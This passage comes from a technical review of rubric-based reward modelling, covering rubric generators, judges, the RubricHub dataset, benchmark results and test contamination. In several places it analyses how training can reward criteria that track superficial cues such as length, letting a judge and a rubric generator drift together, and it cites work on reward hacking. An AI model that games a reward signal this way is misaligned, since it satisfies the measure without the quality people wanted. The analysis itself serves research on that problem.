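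Rubric-RM, which learned by imitation, averaged 70.1% on ten preference tests, slightly below the 71.3% its teachers reached when prompted, with GPT-4.1-Mini writing the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging. A 4B version scored only slightly lower, at 68.4%. In medicine, a version trained on science-related rubrics scored 68.3 as a judge on HealthBench, compared with 51.8 for Qwen3-8B without this training. Using Rubric-RM to train a policy produced a smaller gain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) with its choices raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 21.6 to 23.8 on HealthBench, while the best 7B reasoning judge raised it to 22.7.

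The imitation loss also does not measure how well a rubric serves its purpose. It penalises a generator for expressing a good criterion in different words, but barely penalises one wrong word that reverses a criterion's meaning.

### Training the generator and judge in turn

Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues released in February 2026, rewards a rubric for helping a judge choose correctly. Both models start from Qwen3-8B and first learn by imitation, much as in Rubric-RM. Training then alternates between two phases, using a new part of the general-domain OpenRubrics data in each round:

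1. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge compares the two responses with that rubric and earns a reward for choosing the one labelled better, plus a smaller formatting reward for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for each prompt, and the judge makes one decision with each. A rubric earns 1 if the decision matches the label and 0 if it does not.

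GRPO updates the active model in each phase. Training starts with the judge because an unreliable judge would give the generator a noisy reward. If the judge is right with probability $p$, a 0-or-1 reward has variance $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, when the judge does no better than chance. The generator's reward has a second source of noise because $p$ varies with the rubric.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten tests. Reversing the order of the phases lowered this to 72.4%, but the evidence for the original order is weaker than the averages suggest, because about 1.75 of the 2.4 points come from a single test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%.

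Rubric-ARM's judge compares pairs of responses, so it doesn't produce the weighted share of criteria met that most rubric training uses. For GRPO, Xu and colleagues compare each response with one reference response from the policy, in both orders, and give the response a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) adapts alternating training to a judge that scores one response at a time.

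Scoring responses separately with yes-or-no verdicts produces many ties. To reduce them, Rubric-ARROW replaces each verdict with the judge's confidence, the probability it gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false":

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k d_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad d_k=p_k^{\text{true}}-p_k^{\text{false}}$$

If two responses both meet a criterion, but the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.70 for the other, they now score 0.90 and 0.40.

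The rewards change too. In the judge's phase, the judge samples several scores for each response. A score for the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the other response's average, and a score for the other response earns 1 if it falls below the preferred response's average. In the generator's phase, a rubric earns 1 if the preferred response scores higher under it, minus a penalty for length and repetition. Without that penalty, Rubric-ARROW's average fell from 73.1% to 72.3%.

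| Rubric generator and judge | Responses judged | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | In pairs | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | One at a time | 57.3% |
| Rubric-RM | In pairs | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARROW, imitation only | One at a time | 69.3% |
| Rubric-ARROW | One at a time | 73.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | In pairs | 74.8% |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement over prompting. In Rubric-ARROW, imitation adds 12.0 points and alternating training adds another 3.8. The imitation stage uses judgements from GPT-5-mini, so only alternating training learns from preference labels alone.

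Jiang and colleagues' control exaggerates the benefit of the confidence scores, which they credit with breaking ties without upsetting correct decisions. They compared the confidence scores with random scores on every pair, which overturned many correct decisions. A fairer control would choose at random only when the verdicts tie. Based on their counts, this would give about 78.3% on InfoBench, a test of detailed instructions, and 70.4% on IFBench, another instruction test. The confidence scores reach 83.6% and 70.9%, so they clearly helped on InfoBench but hardly at all on IFBench.

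The gains carried over to the policies trained with these reward models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.0 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval before training. DPO raised this average to 48.6 with preferences from Rubric-RM, 50.7 with those from Rubric-ARROW and 51.7 with those from Rubric-ARM. With GRPO, the same model averaged 65.4 on instruction following and AlpacaEval using the full version of Rubric-ARROW, and 63.6 using the imitation-only version.

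### Criteria that predict the label without describing quality

Both alternating methods reward a rubric only for recovering the preference label, and a rubric can do this without describing quality. Suppose people preferred the longer response in 65% of the training pairs. If the generator writes "explains the topic thoroughly" and the judge credits the longer response, the rubric recovers 65% of the labels. A criterion about the umbilical cord in the labour example might recover barely half, because in most pairs neither response mentions the cord and the judge has to guess.

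Alternating between training the judge and training the generator can strengthen the error. The judge gets more reward if it treats "thoroughly" as "at greater length", and in the next phase the generator gets more reward if its rubrics require thoroughness. Preference accuracy rises in both phases while the criterion drifts away from its ordinary meaning. One safeguard is that these generators do not see the responses, so they cannot write a rubric that simply identifies the preferred one. They can only favour criteria that tend to predict the label on similar prompts.

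In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift in a design without that safeguard. In their method, STEP-GRM, one model sees both responses, writes the criteria, picks the better response or a tie on each criterion, and then states an overall preference. If training rewards only the overall preference, the model can choose a winner from superficial cues and fill in verdicts on the criteria to support it.

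STEP-GRM supervises the criteria and the verdicts separately. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B supplies reference rubrics for the criteria during training. The model rescores its own output with the reference in its context, and training gives most weight to the tokens that become more probable. A separate Qwen3-4B model, kept fixed throughout, acts as a probe for the verdicts. It receives the prompt, the two responses and one criterion, but not the other verdicts or the overall preference. If the model favours response A on all five of its criteria and the probe gives the same verdict on three, the verdict reward is 0.6. The verdict reward has the same weight as the reward for the correct overall preference.

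The training data came from about 109,000 preference pairs in chat, mathematics and code. The team used 20,000 for imitation, 10,000 for the probe and 5,000 of intermediate difficulty for reinforcement learning. The next table compares versions of the model with human feedback on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Training | Correct preference | Criteria matching human reasons | Correct verdicts on matched criteria |
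|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Plus reward for the preference only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the preference raised the model's preference accuracy by 2.2 points but made its criteria and verdicts worse, so accuracy can rise even as the rubric becomes worse at explaining why one response is better. The reference rubrics mainly improved the criteria, and the probe mainly improved the verdicts. These measurements depend on Qwen3.5-Plus, which organised the human feedback and did the matching. Also, one model that writes everything has more freedom to rationalise than a generator that sees only the prompt.

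STEP-GRM built on Qwen3-8B averaged 81.5% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 76.3% for Rubric-RM. RM-Bench tests whether style sways a judge. In the closest controlled comparison, Qwen3-4B scored 79.7% with the full method and 78.3% with only the preference reward, so supervising the intermediate steps added 1.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also performed better after DPO with the 8B STEP-GRM than after DPO with Rubric-RM, but Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with the preference-only version. STEP-GRM needs two responses before it can write criteria, so it cannot supply one fixed rubric for a whole GRPO group.

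### Rewarding coverage without labels

Preference labels also give no reward for an important criterion if both responses in a pair meet it, because it cannot help predict which response is preferred. A later policy might still violate that criterion. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) dropped preference labels and instead compared several rubrics for the same prompt with each other.

The generator is first trained to imitate 180,000 rubrics from the RubricHub collection and 27,000 more synthesised for fields such as law and finance. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which needs only prompts. The generator writes eight rubrics for each prompt. For each rubric, a fixed language model writes one response meant to satisfy it, then checks every response against all eight rubrics. A response written for a broad rubric should also do well on the others.

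Let $s_{ij}$ be the points that the response written from rubric $i$ earns on rubric $j$, and let $P_j$ be the sum of rubric $j$'s positive weights. With $m$ valid rubrics, the comprehensiveness $C_i$ of rubric $i$ is the average rubric reward of its response:

$$C_i=\frac{s_{i1}/P_1+s_{i2}/P_2+\dots+s_{im}/P_m}{m}$$

The discrimination of rubric $j$ is the standard deviation of the scores it gives to the different responses:

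$$d_j=\operatorname{Std}_i\left(\frac{s_{ij}-N_j}{A_j}\right)$$

Here $N_j$ is the sum of the negative weights and $A_j$ is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, which puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A rubric's overall reward is $C_i+0.1\,d_i$.

Suppose the generator writes only three rubrics for the woman in labour. Rubric A checks for transfer (6 points) and cord prolapse (4). Rubric B checks for transfer (6) and heavy bleeding (4). Rubric C checks for a calm tone (5) and short sentences (5). The response written from A also happens to cover heavy bleeding, while the one written from C is pleasant but gives no medical help.

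| Response written from | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Rubric B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Rubric C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Discrimination of the rubric | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 | |

The overall rewards are 0.87 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.36 for C, so training would make rubrics like A more likely and rubrics like C less likely.

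Each criterion's reward also rises by 0.1 times the standard deviation of its verdicts and falls by 0.1 times the share of criteria in its rubric that have exactly the same verdicts. The criterion's tokens receive this adjusted reward, so GRPO can favour one criterion over another within the same rubric. The penalty for repetition can also fall on criteria that test different things. In rubric B, the first two responses meet both criteria and the third meets neither, so transfer and bleeding count as duplicates and each loses 0.05. Such coincidences are less likely with eight responses, but criteria that every response meets still count as duplicates of one another.

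The comprehensiveness reward has weaknesses too. If all the rubrics contain the same false claim or leave out the cord, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. An eccentric criterion can even raise a rubric's reward. If rubric A also required the name of the nearest bus stop, the response written from A could include it and keep its full score on A, while the other responses would lose points. GRPO rewards relative success, so A would gain, though with eight rubrics each counts for only an eighth of the average. The reward also favours long rubrics, because responses written from them cover more.

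Chen and colleagues tested GenRubric on 700 prompts with expert rubrics in healthcare, finance, law and research. They ranked responses from eight models with the generated rubrics and with the expert rubrics, using Qwen3.5-27B as the verifier for both.

| Rubric generator | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Pairs ordered as by experts | Rubric length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-8B | 0.452 | 60.9% | 1,253 |
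| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.434 | 58.0% | 647 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 0.261 | 35.3% | 188 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 0.244 | 31.3% | 144 |
| Rubric-ARROW-8B | 0.221 | 26.9% | 109 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.206 | 40.0% | 232 |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation rose from 0.170 to 0.324 with imitation and to 0.452 with reinforcement learning. With the comprehensiveness term alone, it reached 0.438, so the other terms added little. Among the three responses that experts ranked highest for each prompt, the trained model's correlation was 0.209, compared with 0.171 for GPT-5.2.

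GenRubric's rubrics are nearly twice as long as GPT-5.2's, which complicates the comparison because more criteria mean both better coverage and fewer ties. Asking GPT-5.2 for rubrics of the same length would show how much training added beyond length. The experiment measures agreement on fixed responses, and high agreement doesn't guarantee that training a policy on these rubrics would improve it.

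### Trained and prompted generators compared

The earlier generators, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW, beat prompted Qwen3-8B by about 16 points on preference tests when used with their own judges. Surprisingly, the table above shows that with an outside verifier, their rubrics agree with experts only slightly more than the prompted model's do, and they order fewer pairs correctly. Their short rubrics probably produce more ties, which would explain part of the weaker result. But much of the 16-point gain may have come from the trained judge, or from a generator and judge that work well only with each other.

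Yang and colleagues also tested these generators with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier instead of the generators' own judges. They used the same verifier and nine test sets as in their rerun of RRD, and ties earned half credit. All three trained generators had lower average scores than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a direct prompt.

| Rubric generator | Nine test sets | RM-Bench safety | Average of the other eight |
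|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct prompt | 70.11% | 89.91% | 67.6% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 68.46% | 74.14% | 67.7% |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 67.95% | 74.77% | 67.1% |
| Rubric-ARROW-8B | 63.93% | 65.82% | 63.7% |

All of Rubric-ARM's deficit against Gemini comes from safety, as does most of Rubric-RM's. On the other eight sets, Rubric-ARM matches Gemini overall, because it does better on chat and reasoning but worse on knowledge and mathematics. Only Rubric-ARROW is clearly behind Gemini more generally.

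The STEP-GRM experiments help to explain the safety results because they tested the three as complete reward models. On RM-Bench safety, Rubric-RM scored 89.2%, so its judge seems to make up for what its rubrics miss. Rubric-ARROW scored 71.4% and Rubric-ARM 62.3%. All three start from Qwen3-8B and use OpenRubrics data, which suggests that alternating training made the Rubric-ARROW and Rubric-ARM judges worse at handling safety, although differences in the data used could also be responsible.

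Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a generator to its training domains. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the trained generators are open 8B models and the prompted one is Gemini, a proprietary model. They did not test a prompted Qwen3-8B, so a trained generator could have improved greatly on its base model and still lost to Gemini. They also evaluated the generators without the judges used in training and weighted every criterion equally, even though OpenRubrics distinguishes hard rules from principles.

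The comparison is more useful for choosing a generator. A developer who already uses GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier has little reason to replace a direct prompt to Gemini with one of these three generators, except perhaps to save money on a very large set of prompts. GenRubric was not in the comparison, but its results against GPT-5.2 suggest that a small trained generator can compete with a much larger prompted one. To separate the effect of training from the effects of model and length, researchers could run GenRubric, prompted Qwen3-8B and Gemini with the same verifier and a fixed rubric length, then train a policy on each set of rubrics.

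## Shared rubric collections: RubricHub and its alternatives

A team without its own rubric generator can train on published rubrics. RubricHub, the largest of the three collections compared below, has about 110,000 prompts, each with a rubric. A group from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities released it in January 2026. GenRubric was trained to imitate its rubrics, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used them in its experiments, so faults in the collection can also affect later work.

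*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes its prompts from eleven earlier datasets. Medicine and science each supply 27.1% of the prompts, instruction following 20.9%, writing 15.9% and general chat about 9%. In medicine and writing, the average rubric has more than 30 criteria, about four times as many as in the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues.

### How the pipeline writes a rubric

The pipeline has three stages:

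1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference response, then writes 3 to 25 criteria worth up to 10 points each. Several models do this separately, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.
2. A model merges their lists.
3. A model compares two high-scoring responses and adds stricter criteria that only the better one should meet. Li and colleagues call this difficulty evolution.

Li and colleagues also list 13 principles for a good rubric. For example, each criterion should test one thing, criteria should not overlap, and three or more graders should reach consistent scores. Their first-stage instructions tell the model to treat the reference response as authoritative and to cover everything needed to recreate its strengths. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko and colleagues instead tell their generator that a reference is only one example of a good response and that other good responses should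 still pass. RubricHub's wording makes a model more likely to turn an incidental feature of the reference into a requirement.

In the second stage, the model may merge two criteria only if they have exactly the same meaning and scope, and the merged criterion keeps the higher weight. This prevents narrow criteria from being merged into broad ones, but most of the overlap remains.

Difficulty evolution resembles Chasing the Tail, but it only adds criteria, without rewriting or deleting existing ones. The paper does not describe a later step that checks the added criteria against the user's request or shortens rubrics with more than 25 criteria.

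### A medical rubric stage by stage

One prompt in the paper's appendix comes from a patient who had ankle surgery on 28 May and has recently had the cast removed. The patient's right foot turns red, without pain, when both feet are on the floor, and the patient wants to know why. The finished rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points in total. The paper does not label them by stage, but their order and content suggest this division:

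| Probable origin | Criteria | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's list | 17 | 125 | Explains that gravity and changes in circulation after surgery cause the redness (10); lists warning signs that need urgent attention (10); tells the patient to inform the surgeon (9) |
| What merging kept from another model's list | 8 | 61 | Explains that blood pools because of gravity and poorly constricting vessels (10); lists warning signs of a clot or infection (9); treats the lack of pain as a good sign (8) |
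| Difficulty evolution | 5 | 42 | Uses the exact phrase "dependent rubor" and defines it (10); puts the warnings in a numbered list with bold headings (9); includes the sentence "I am an AI assistant" in a disclaimer (8) |

The first 17 criteria would make a good rubric by themselves. They cover the cause, the danger signs and what to do next, and they require language that a patient can understand. Of the next eight, only the one about pain adds much. The others mostly repeat earlier criteria, which gives the same points more weight.

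The five added criteria mostly check incidental details. The two not shown in the table require the exact term "vasomotor instability" and the heading "What to Expect Next". They probably describe features that one of the two compared responses happened to have. A doctor could meet every criterion except the five added ones and still score only 186/228, or 0.82. The phrase "dependent rubor" could mislead and needlessly frighten a patient who looks it up, because it usually refers to a sign of blocked arteries in the leg.

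Other examples in the appendix have similar problems. One user asks for lists of activities and outcomes for a training module without specifying how many, but the rubric requires exactly seven activities and five outcomes. In a geometry problem worth 110 points, a solution loses 24 points for an arithmetic slip that leads to the wrong answer, while a correct solution loses 18 if it lacks a prescribed final line and cross-referenced step numbers.

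The rubric in the instruction-following example checks too little, because it has no explicit check that the answer is correct. The task is to give the total number of security features in four software packages, which is 48, in a response that contains five placeholders, at least two uses of the letter g and no commas. A program can check these last three rules, and the only other criterion is whether the response addresses the question.

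Five examples can't show how common these faults are across 110,000 rubrics, but they weaken the paper's evidence that the rubrics are discriminating. Li and colleagues report that even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones they trained, averages only about 0.6. They interpret this as room for improvement, but arbitrary formatting demands would also lower the average.

### Training on the collection

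Li and colleagues used the rubrics to select fine-tuning data and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. They started from the 4B and 14B base versions of Qwen3, which had not been trained as chat assistants.

For fine-tuning, GPT-5.1 wrote six responses to each prompt in a random sample. The team kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt if its rubric score exceeded 0.6, and fine-tuned the policy on 30,000 of these responses. For reinforcement learning, the team trained the policy with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. The verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, checked one criterion at a time. At 30 criteria per rubric, one pass through the medical prompts takes about 7 million verifier calls.

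The table shows results for the 14B policy, along with Qwen's official chat version of the same base model.

| Model | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | Arena-Hard V2 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 22.8 | 50.3 | 5.2 | 38.8 |
| Official Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 46.7 | 70.2 | 21.0 | 51.1 |
| Base with rubric-filtered fine-tuning | 44.4 | 67.3 | 34.9 | 45.8 |
| Base with reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 79.5 | 65.6 | 58.4 |
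| Base with both | 69.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 67.2 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning brought the base model close to the official version in medicine, but choosing responses by rubric accounts for only a small part of that gain. In a separate test, selecting from 12 candidate responses per prompt instead of using one raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 43.6 to 48.8. Most of the rest of the gain probably came from imitating GPT-5.1.

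Reinforcement learning produced larger gains. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the five fields, so the scores in the last two Qwen rows appear to come from several specialised models. On HealthBench, the accuracy, completeness and communication scores rose together during training.

Li and colleagues emphasise that a 14B model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, by 69.3 to 67.2. They took GPT-5's score from a published source, so differences in the testing set-up may explain some of the 2-point gap. Other scores in the table also make the result less surprising. GPT-5 leads by 27 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions have known answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.8 on GPQA-Diamond but only 49.3 on HealthBench. Training on long medical checklists seems to have taught the 14B model to write the thorough answers that HealthBench rewards, which is useful but isn't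 evidence that it knows more medicine than GPT-5.

### How much the refinements add

The paper also tests the pipeline one step at a time, using reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B-Base is again the policy and GPT-OSS-120B the verifier.

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| One direct request to GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Plus principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
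| Plus merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Plus difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Training on the simplest rubrics accounts for 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained on HealthBench (88%), and the refinements add the other 5.3. On LLMEval-Med, a physician-validated clinical benchmark, the refinements add 7.8 points, half of them from difficulty evolution.

Even the first 38.1 points are not all due to the rubrics. A base model has not learned to answer questions helpfully, and almost any reasonable reward would teach it to do so to some extent. Training another policy on a judge's ratings without a rubric would show how much the simplest rubrics contributed. The refinements also made the rubrics longer, and the experiment has no control in which GPT-5.1 is just asked for a longer list. The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so the 1.2-point steps on HealthBench could be due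 to chance.

Difficulty evolution seems to have helped despite the odd criteria in the appendix. The printed examples may be worse than average, and strict criteria can break ties between good responses. A policy that adds superfluous headings would also lose no points for them on a benchmark that doesn't test for them.

A second experiment suggests that better rubrics matter much more. Li and colleagues took the prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the original rubrics with new ones from their pipeline, and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on each version. On HealthBench, the model scored 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, the score rose from 76.7 to 82.5.

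The 14.4-point gain on HealthBench and the 5.3-point gain from refinement are compatible because they are measured against different baseline rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the original medical rubrics, which are short, while the newer GPT-5.1 wrote the simplest rubrics in the step-by-step test. Those simple rubrics reached 60.9 on RubricHub's own prompts, close to the full pipeline's 62.1 on the older prompts. The different prompts make this comparison imprecise, but it suggests that most of the 14.4 points came from the stronger generator. Having GPT-5.1 write simple rubrics for the older prompts would test this.

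The choice of verifier made about as much difference as all the refinements combined. With the full RubricHub rubrics and Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, the policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench, slightly below the 60.9 it scored with the simplest rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. With the full rubrics, it scored 66.4 when Qwen3-235B was the verifier, about the same as with GPT-OSS-120B, but Qwen3-235B ran several times more slowly. A developer using a 7B verifier should probably upgrade it before building elaborate rubrics.

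### Why RubricHub dropped negative criteria

Li and colleagues also built a generator that writes only penalties, each worth between −1 and −10 points. Adding these penalties to the reward lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2 and the LLMEval-Med score from 75.3 to 74.2. They therefore gave every criterion in RubricHub a positive weight. The size of the LLMEval-Med drop is uncertain because the same positive-only set-up scores 79.5 elsewhere in the paper.

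They blame the verifier, which they say judges negative criteria inaccurately, but they cite HealthBench for this and do not measure it in their own experiment. The wording of the criteria could easily cause such mistakes. Every penalty begins with a phrase such as "Penalize if", but the verifier has to decide whether the response "meets" the criterion. For "Penalize if the response ignores a constraint", a verifier might wrongly mark a response that respects the constraint as meeting the criterion, and so deduct points for good behaviour.

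The reward formula may also have contributed. The paper gives only the version that divides by the sum of all weights, and does not state whether the team adjusted it. If they used it unchanged, any prompt whose negative weights outweighed its positive ones would have a negative denominator, which would reverse the ranking of its responses.

The result is therefore evidence against this particular way of writing and scoring penalties more than against checking for faults. A designer can instead word a pitfall positively, as Gunjal and colleagues did and as RubricHub does in places. The ankle rubric gives 8 points to a response that "does not give advice that conflicts with post-surgical instructions". Because the rubric is so long, however, breaking this rule lowers the reward by only 8/228, or 0.035, which is less than the reduction for leaving out the phrase "dependent rubor".

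When Chen and colleagues adapted RubricHub's pipeline to write the extra 27,000 rubrics for GenRubric, they made the opposite choice and included negative criteria, limited to explicit and observable errors. That restriction should make the criteria easier to verify, but they did not compare results with and without negative criteria.

### Three collections compared

OpenRubrics and the dataset from *Rubrics as Rewards* are the closest alternatives to RubricHub. *AMARIS* (2026), a method that improves rubrics during training, draws on both OpenRubrics and RubricHub. Its appendix gives the size of OpenRubrics.

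| | RubricHub | OpenRubrics | Rubrics as Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 110,000 prompts | 35,622 training examples | About 40,000 prompts |
| Fields | Medicine, science, instruction following, writing, chat | General chat, instruction following, science, medicine | Medicine, science |
| Writer of the rubrics | Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-4.1-Mini | GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science |
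| Written from | Prompt and strong responses | Prompt and ranked responses | Prompt and reference answer |
| Main validation | Policy training; people checked verdicts on 940 criteria | Each rubric must lead a judge to the labelled preference | Policy training; comparison with physicians' rubrics on HealthBench prompts |
| First release | January 2026 | October 2025 | July 2025 |

The best choice depends mainly on how the reward will work. RubricHub's weighted criteria suit a verifier that scores one response at a time. OpenRubrics is better for training a judge that compares two responses, since every rubric comes with a labelled pair. The *Rubrics as Rewards* dataset is narrower and older, but its short rubrics need about a quarter as many verifier calls as RubricHub's medical ones.

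The current sizes may differ from those in the table. In August 2026, the GenRubric paper reported training on 180,000 examples released by RubricHub, but the abstract Li and colleagues published in July still gives 110,000. Adding the 30,000 fine-tuning examples would bring that to only 140,000. The GenRubric paper does not explain the difference. A later expansion of the download is the simplest explanation, but neither paper confirms it.

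OpenRubrics has probably changed as well. A Hugging Face dataset from April 2026 has "openrubrics-v2" in its name, which suggests that a second version exists. The dataset has 51,900 rows, but the second version may be a different size, because another researcher uploaded this dataset with rubrics from a newer model.

Licences are also unclear. The RubricHub paper links to its code but states no licence for the rubrics, and the prompts come from eleven sources that may have different terms. AMARIS states that it uses data released without a separate redistribution licence only as a cited research artefact. A company that wants to train a commercial model would need clearer terms.

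### Other ways to share rubrics

Several projects from 2026 could supply or support further collections. One of them, *Writer-R1*, used the open model Qwen3-32B to produce rubrics for 19,000 writing prompts, then trained a 4B generator to imitate them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's responses scored 0.864 after it revised them using the generator's criteria, compared with 0.838 after it used human-written rubrics. Revision is an easier test of rubrics than training a policy, because the model sees each rubric only briefly and has less opportunity to exploit its faults.

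*ARES* (2026) writes both questions and rubrics from source documents. A model checks that each question makes sense without the document, that the document supports the answer, and that the question doesn't give the answer away. It also rejects questions that are vague, purely subjective or answerable with yes or no. Developers can then trace every factual criterion to a text, which none of the three larger collections allows for all its rubrics. However, the filter removes much of the advice and creative writing for which developers most need rubrics.

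Teams can also share the method instead of the data. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) adapts the instructions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, including their four labels, to generate new rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) provides open-source software for applying rubrics. Each judge checks each criterion in a separate call, and the software stores the answers, tracks the cost and can resume an interrupted run. Using the same software would make scores from different collections easier to compare, but it would not fix errors in the criteria.

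### What a shared collection needs

A useful release would record which model wrote each criterion, which response that model was given, and which stage added the criterion. A user of RubricHub could then remove the criteria that difficulty evolution added and train a policy on the rest. Every release also needs a version number, because two teams can currently both report training on RubricHub when one used 110,000 examples and the other 180,000.

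People should also audit whether the criteria are worth applying. Li and colleagues had people and models judge whether responses met 940 criteria. Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.58 for a 7B verifier and between 0.74 and 0.80 for three verifiers of 30B or more. This shows that large verifiers can apply the criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria are good ones. For example, a person and a model would readily agree on whether a response contains the phrase "dependent rubor", even if responses shouldn't be graded on that.

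A small audit could estimate the share of unjustified criteria to within about 5 percentage points. Reviewers would read one randomly chosen criterion from each of 400 prompts and note whether it followed from the user's request. Measuring the rate of errors in medical facts would require expert reviewers and probably a larger sample, since these errors should be rarer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests a quick way to find criteria that need attention. A model given only a rubric's text, without the response, predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance on both HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. The paper links this partly to ambiguous wording and recommends testing rubrics before use. Some predictability is harmless, because almost every response meets an easy criterion and few meet a hard one. But if the text alone predicts the verdict almost perfectly, the criterion is unlikely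 to help separate responses, whatever the cause.

A collection must also exclude the prompts that researchers use for testing. RubricHub includes prompts from ResearchQA, which Li and colleagues also use as a test, and they do not say whether they removed the test questions from training. Their best 14B policy scores 86.2 on ResearchQA, compared with 77.6 for GPT-5. Overlap is unlikely to explain most of that lead, since the policy trained only on the *Rubrics as Rewards* prompts already scored 82.5, but it could explain some of the remaining 3.7 points.

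Later users inherit this problem. *RubricRAG* excludes the test prompt when it searches ResearchRubrics for similar examples, the minimum precaution for any shared store. The GenRubric team removed all 600 of its HealthBench and PRBench test prompts from its reinforcement learning data, and discarded every rubric and answer that came with the remaining prompts. It describes no similar check of the 180,000 RubricHub examples. It also says that the non-finance parts of ProfBench, a test of professional knowledge, were absent from training. Those parts include physics and chemistry. RubricHub draws science questions from MegaScience, which covers both subjects, so the generator has probably trained on these subjects even if the test prompts are new to it.

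### Do generated rubrics work across models?

Using a shared collection means assuming that a rubric written by one model can guide other policies and verifiers. The main evidence against this assumption comes from *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026). In its GER-Eval study, language models designed their own criteria for evaluating text and then scored texts with them. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models diverged from one another. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of rubric research that the common practice of generating rubrics once and applying them to all models is methodologically flawed.

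This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because models can disagree in two ways. They may choose different criteria, or they may apply the same criterion differently. Broad criteria such as coherence leave more room for the second kind of disagreement than narrow yes-or-no criteria do. The kappa values for RubricHub suggest that verifiers of 30B or more apply its criteria fairly consistently. GenRubric's results also support this. When GLM-5.2 replaced Qwen3.5-27B as the verifier, all three trained generators still agreed with expert rubrics much more closely than their base models did.

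Siro and colleagues also found that proprietary models such as GPT-4o agreed more and generalised better across models than open ones such as Llama. This suggests that more capable models may diverge less, but it does not show how newer models would compare.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of criteria. If GPT-5.1 and Gemini produce different criteria, a rubric from either one will train the policy towards that model's preferences. RubricHub tries to solve this by keeping almost all the criteria from both models. This widens coverage but also keeps each model's odd criteria, and merging raised the HealthBench score by only 1.2 points. People also disagree about rubrics, as the business cases showed, so some divergence between models is legitimate.

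Differences between rubrics matter for training only if they change how responses are ranked. Two rubrics can share few criteria and still rank the same answers highest. RubricHub's pipeline produces a separate list of criteria from each model before merging the lists. If Li and colleagues released them, other researchers could score the same responses with each list and measure how often the rankings conflict.

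## Measuring what a rubric leaves out

Comparing the rankings from two generated rubrics can't reveal something that both omit, so researchers usually compare a generated rubric with an expert's. "Coverage" can then mean three things. Criterion matching is the share of the expert's criteria that the generated rubric also contains. Ranking agreement is how similarly the two rubrics order the same responses. Full coverage is how much of what matters for a prompt the generated rubric checks. Researchers can measure the first two directly, but not full coverage, because nobody has a complete list of what matters, and an expert's rubric only approximates one.

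These measures can give different results. Suppose a rubric for the woman in labour omits the umbilical cord, and none of the test responses mentions it either. The omission lowers the criterion-matching score but leaves ranking agreement unchanged, because every response would have failed the missing criterion. During training, however, a policy that later wrote the correct first aid for the cord would get no credit for it.

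### Matching an expert's criteria

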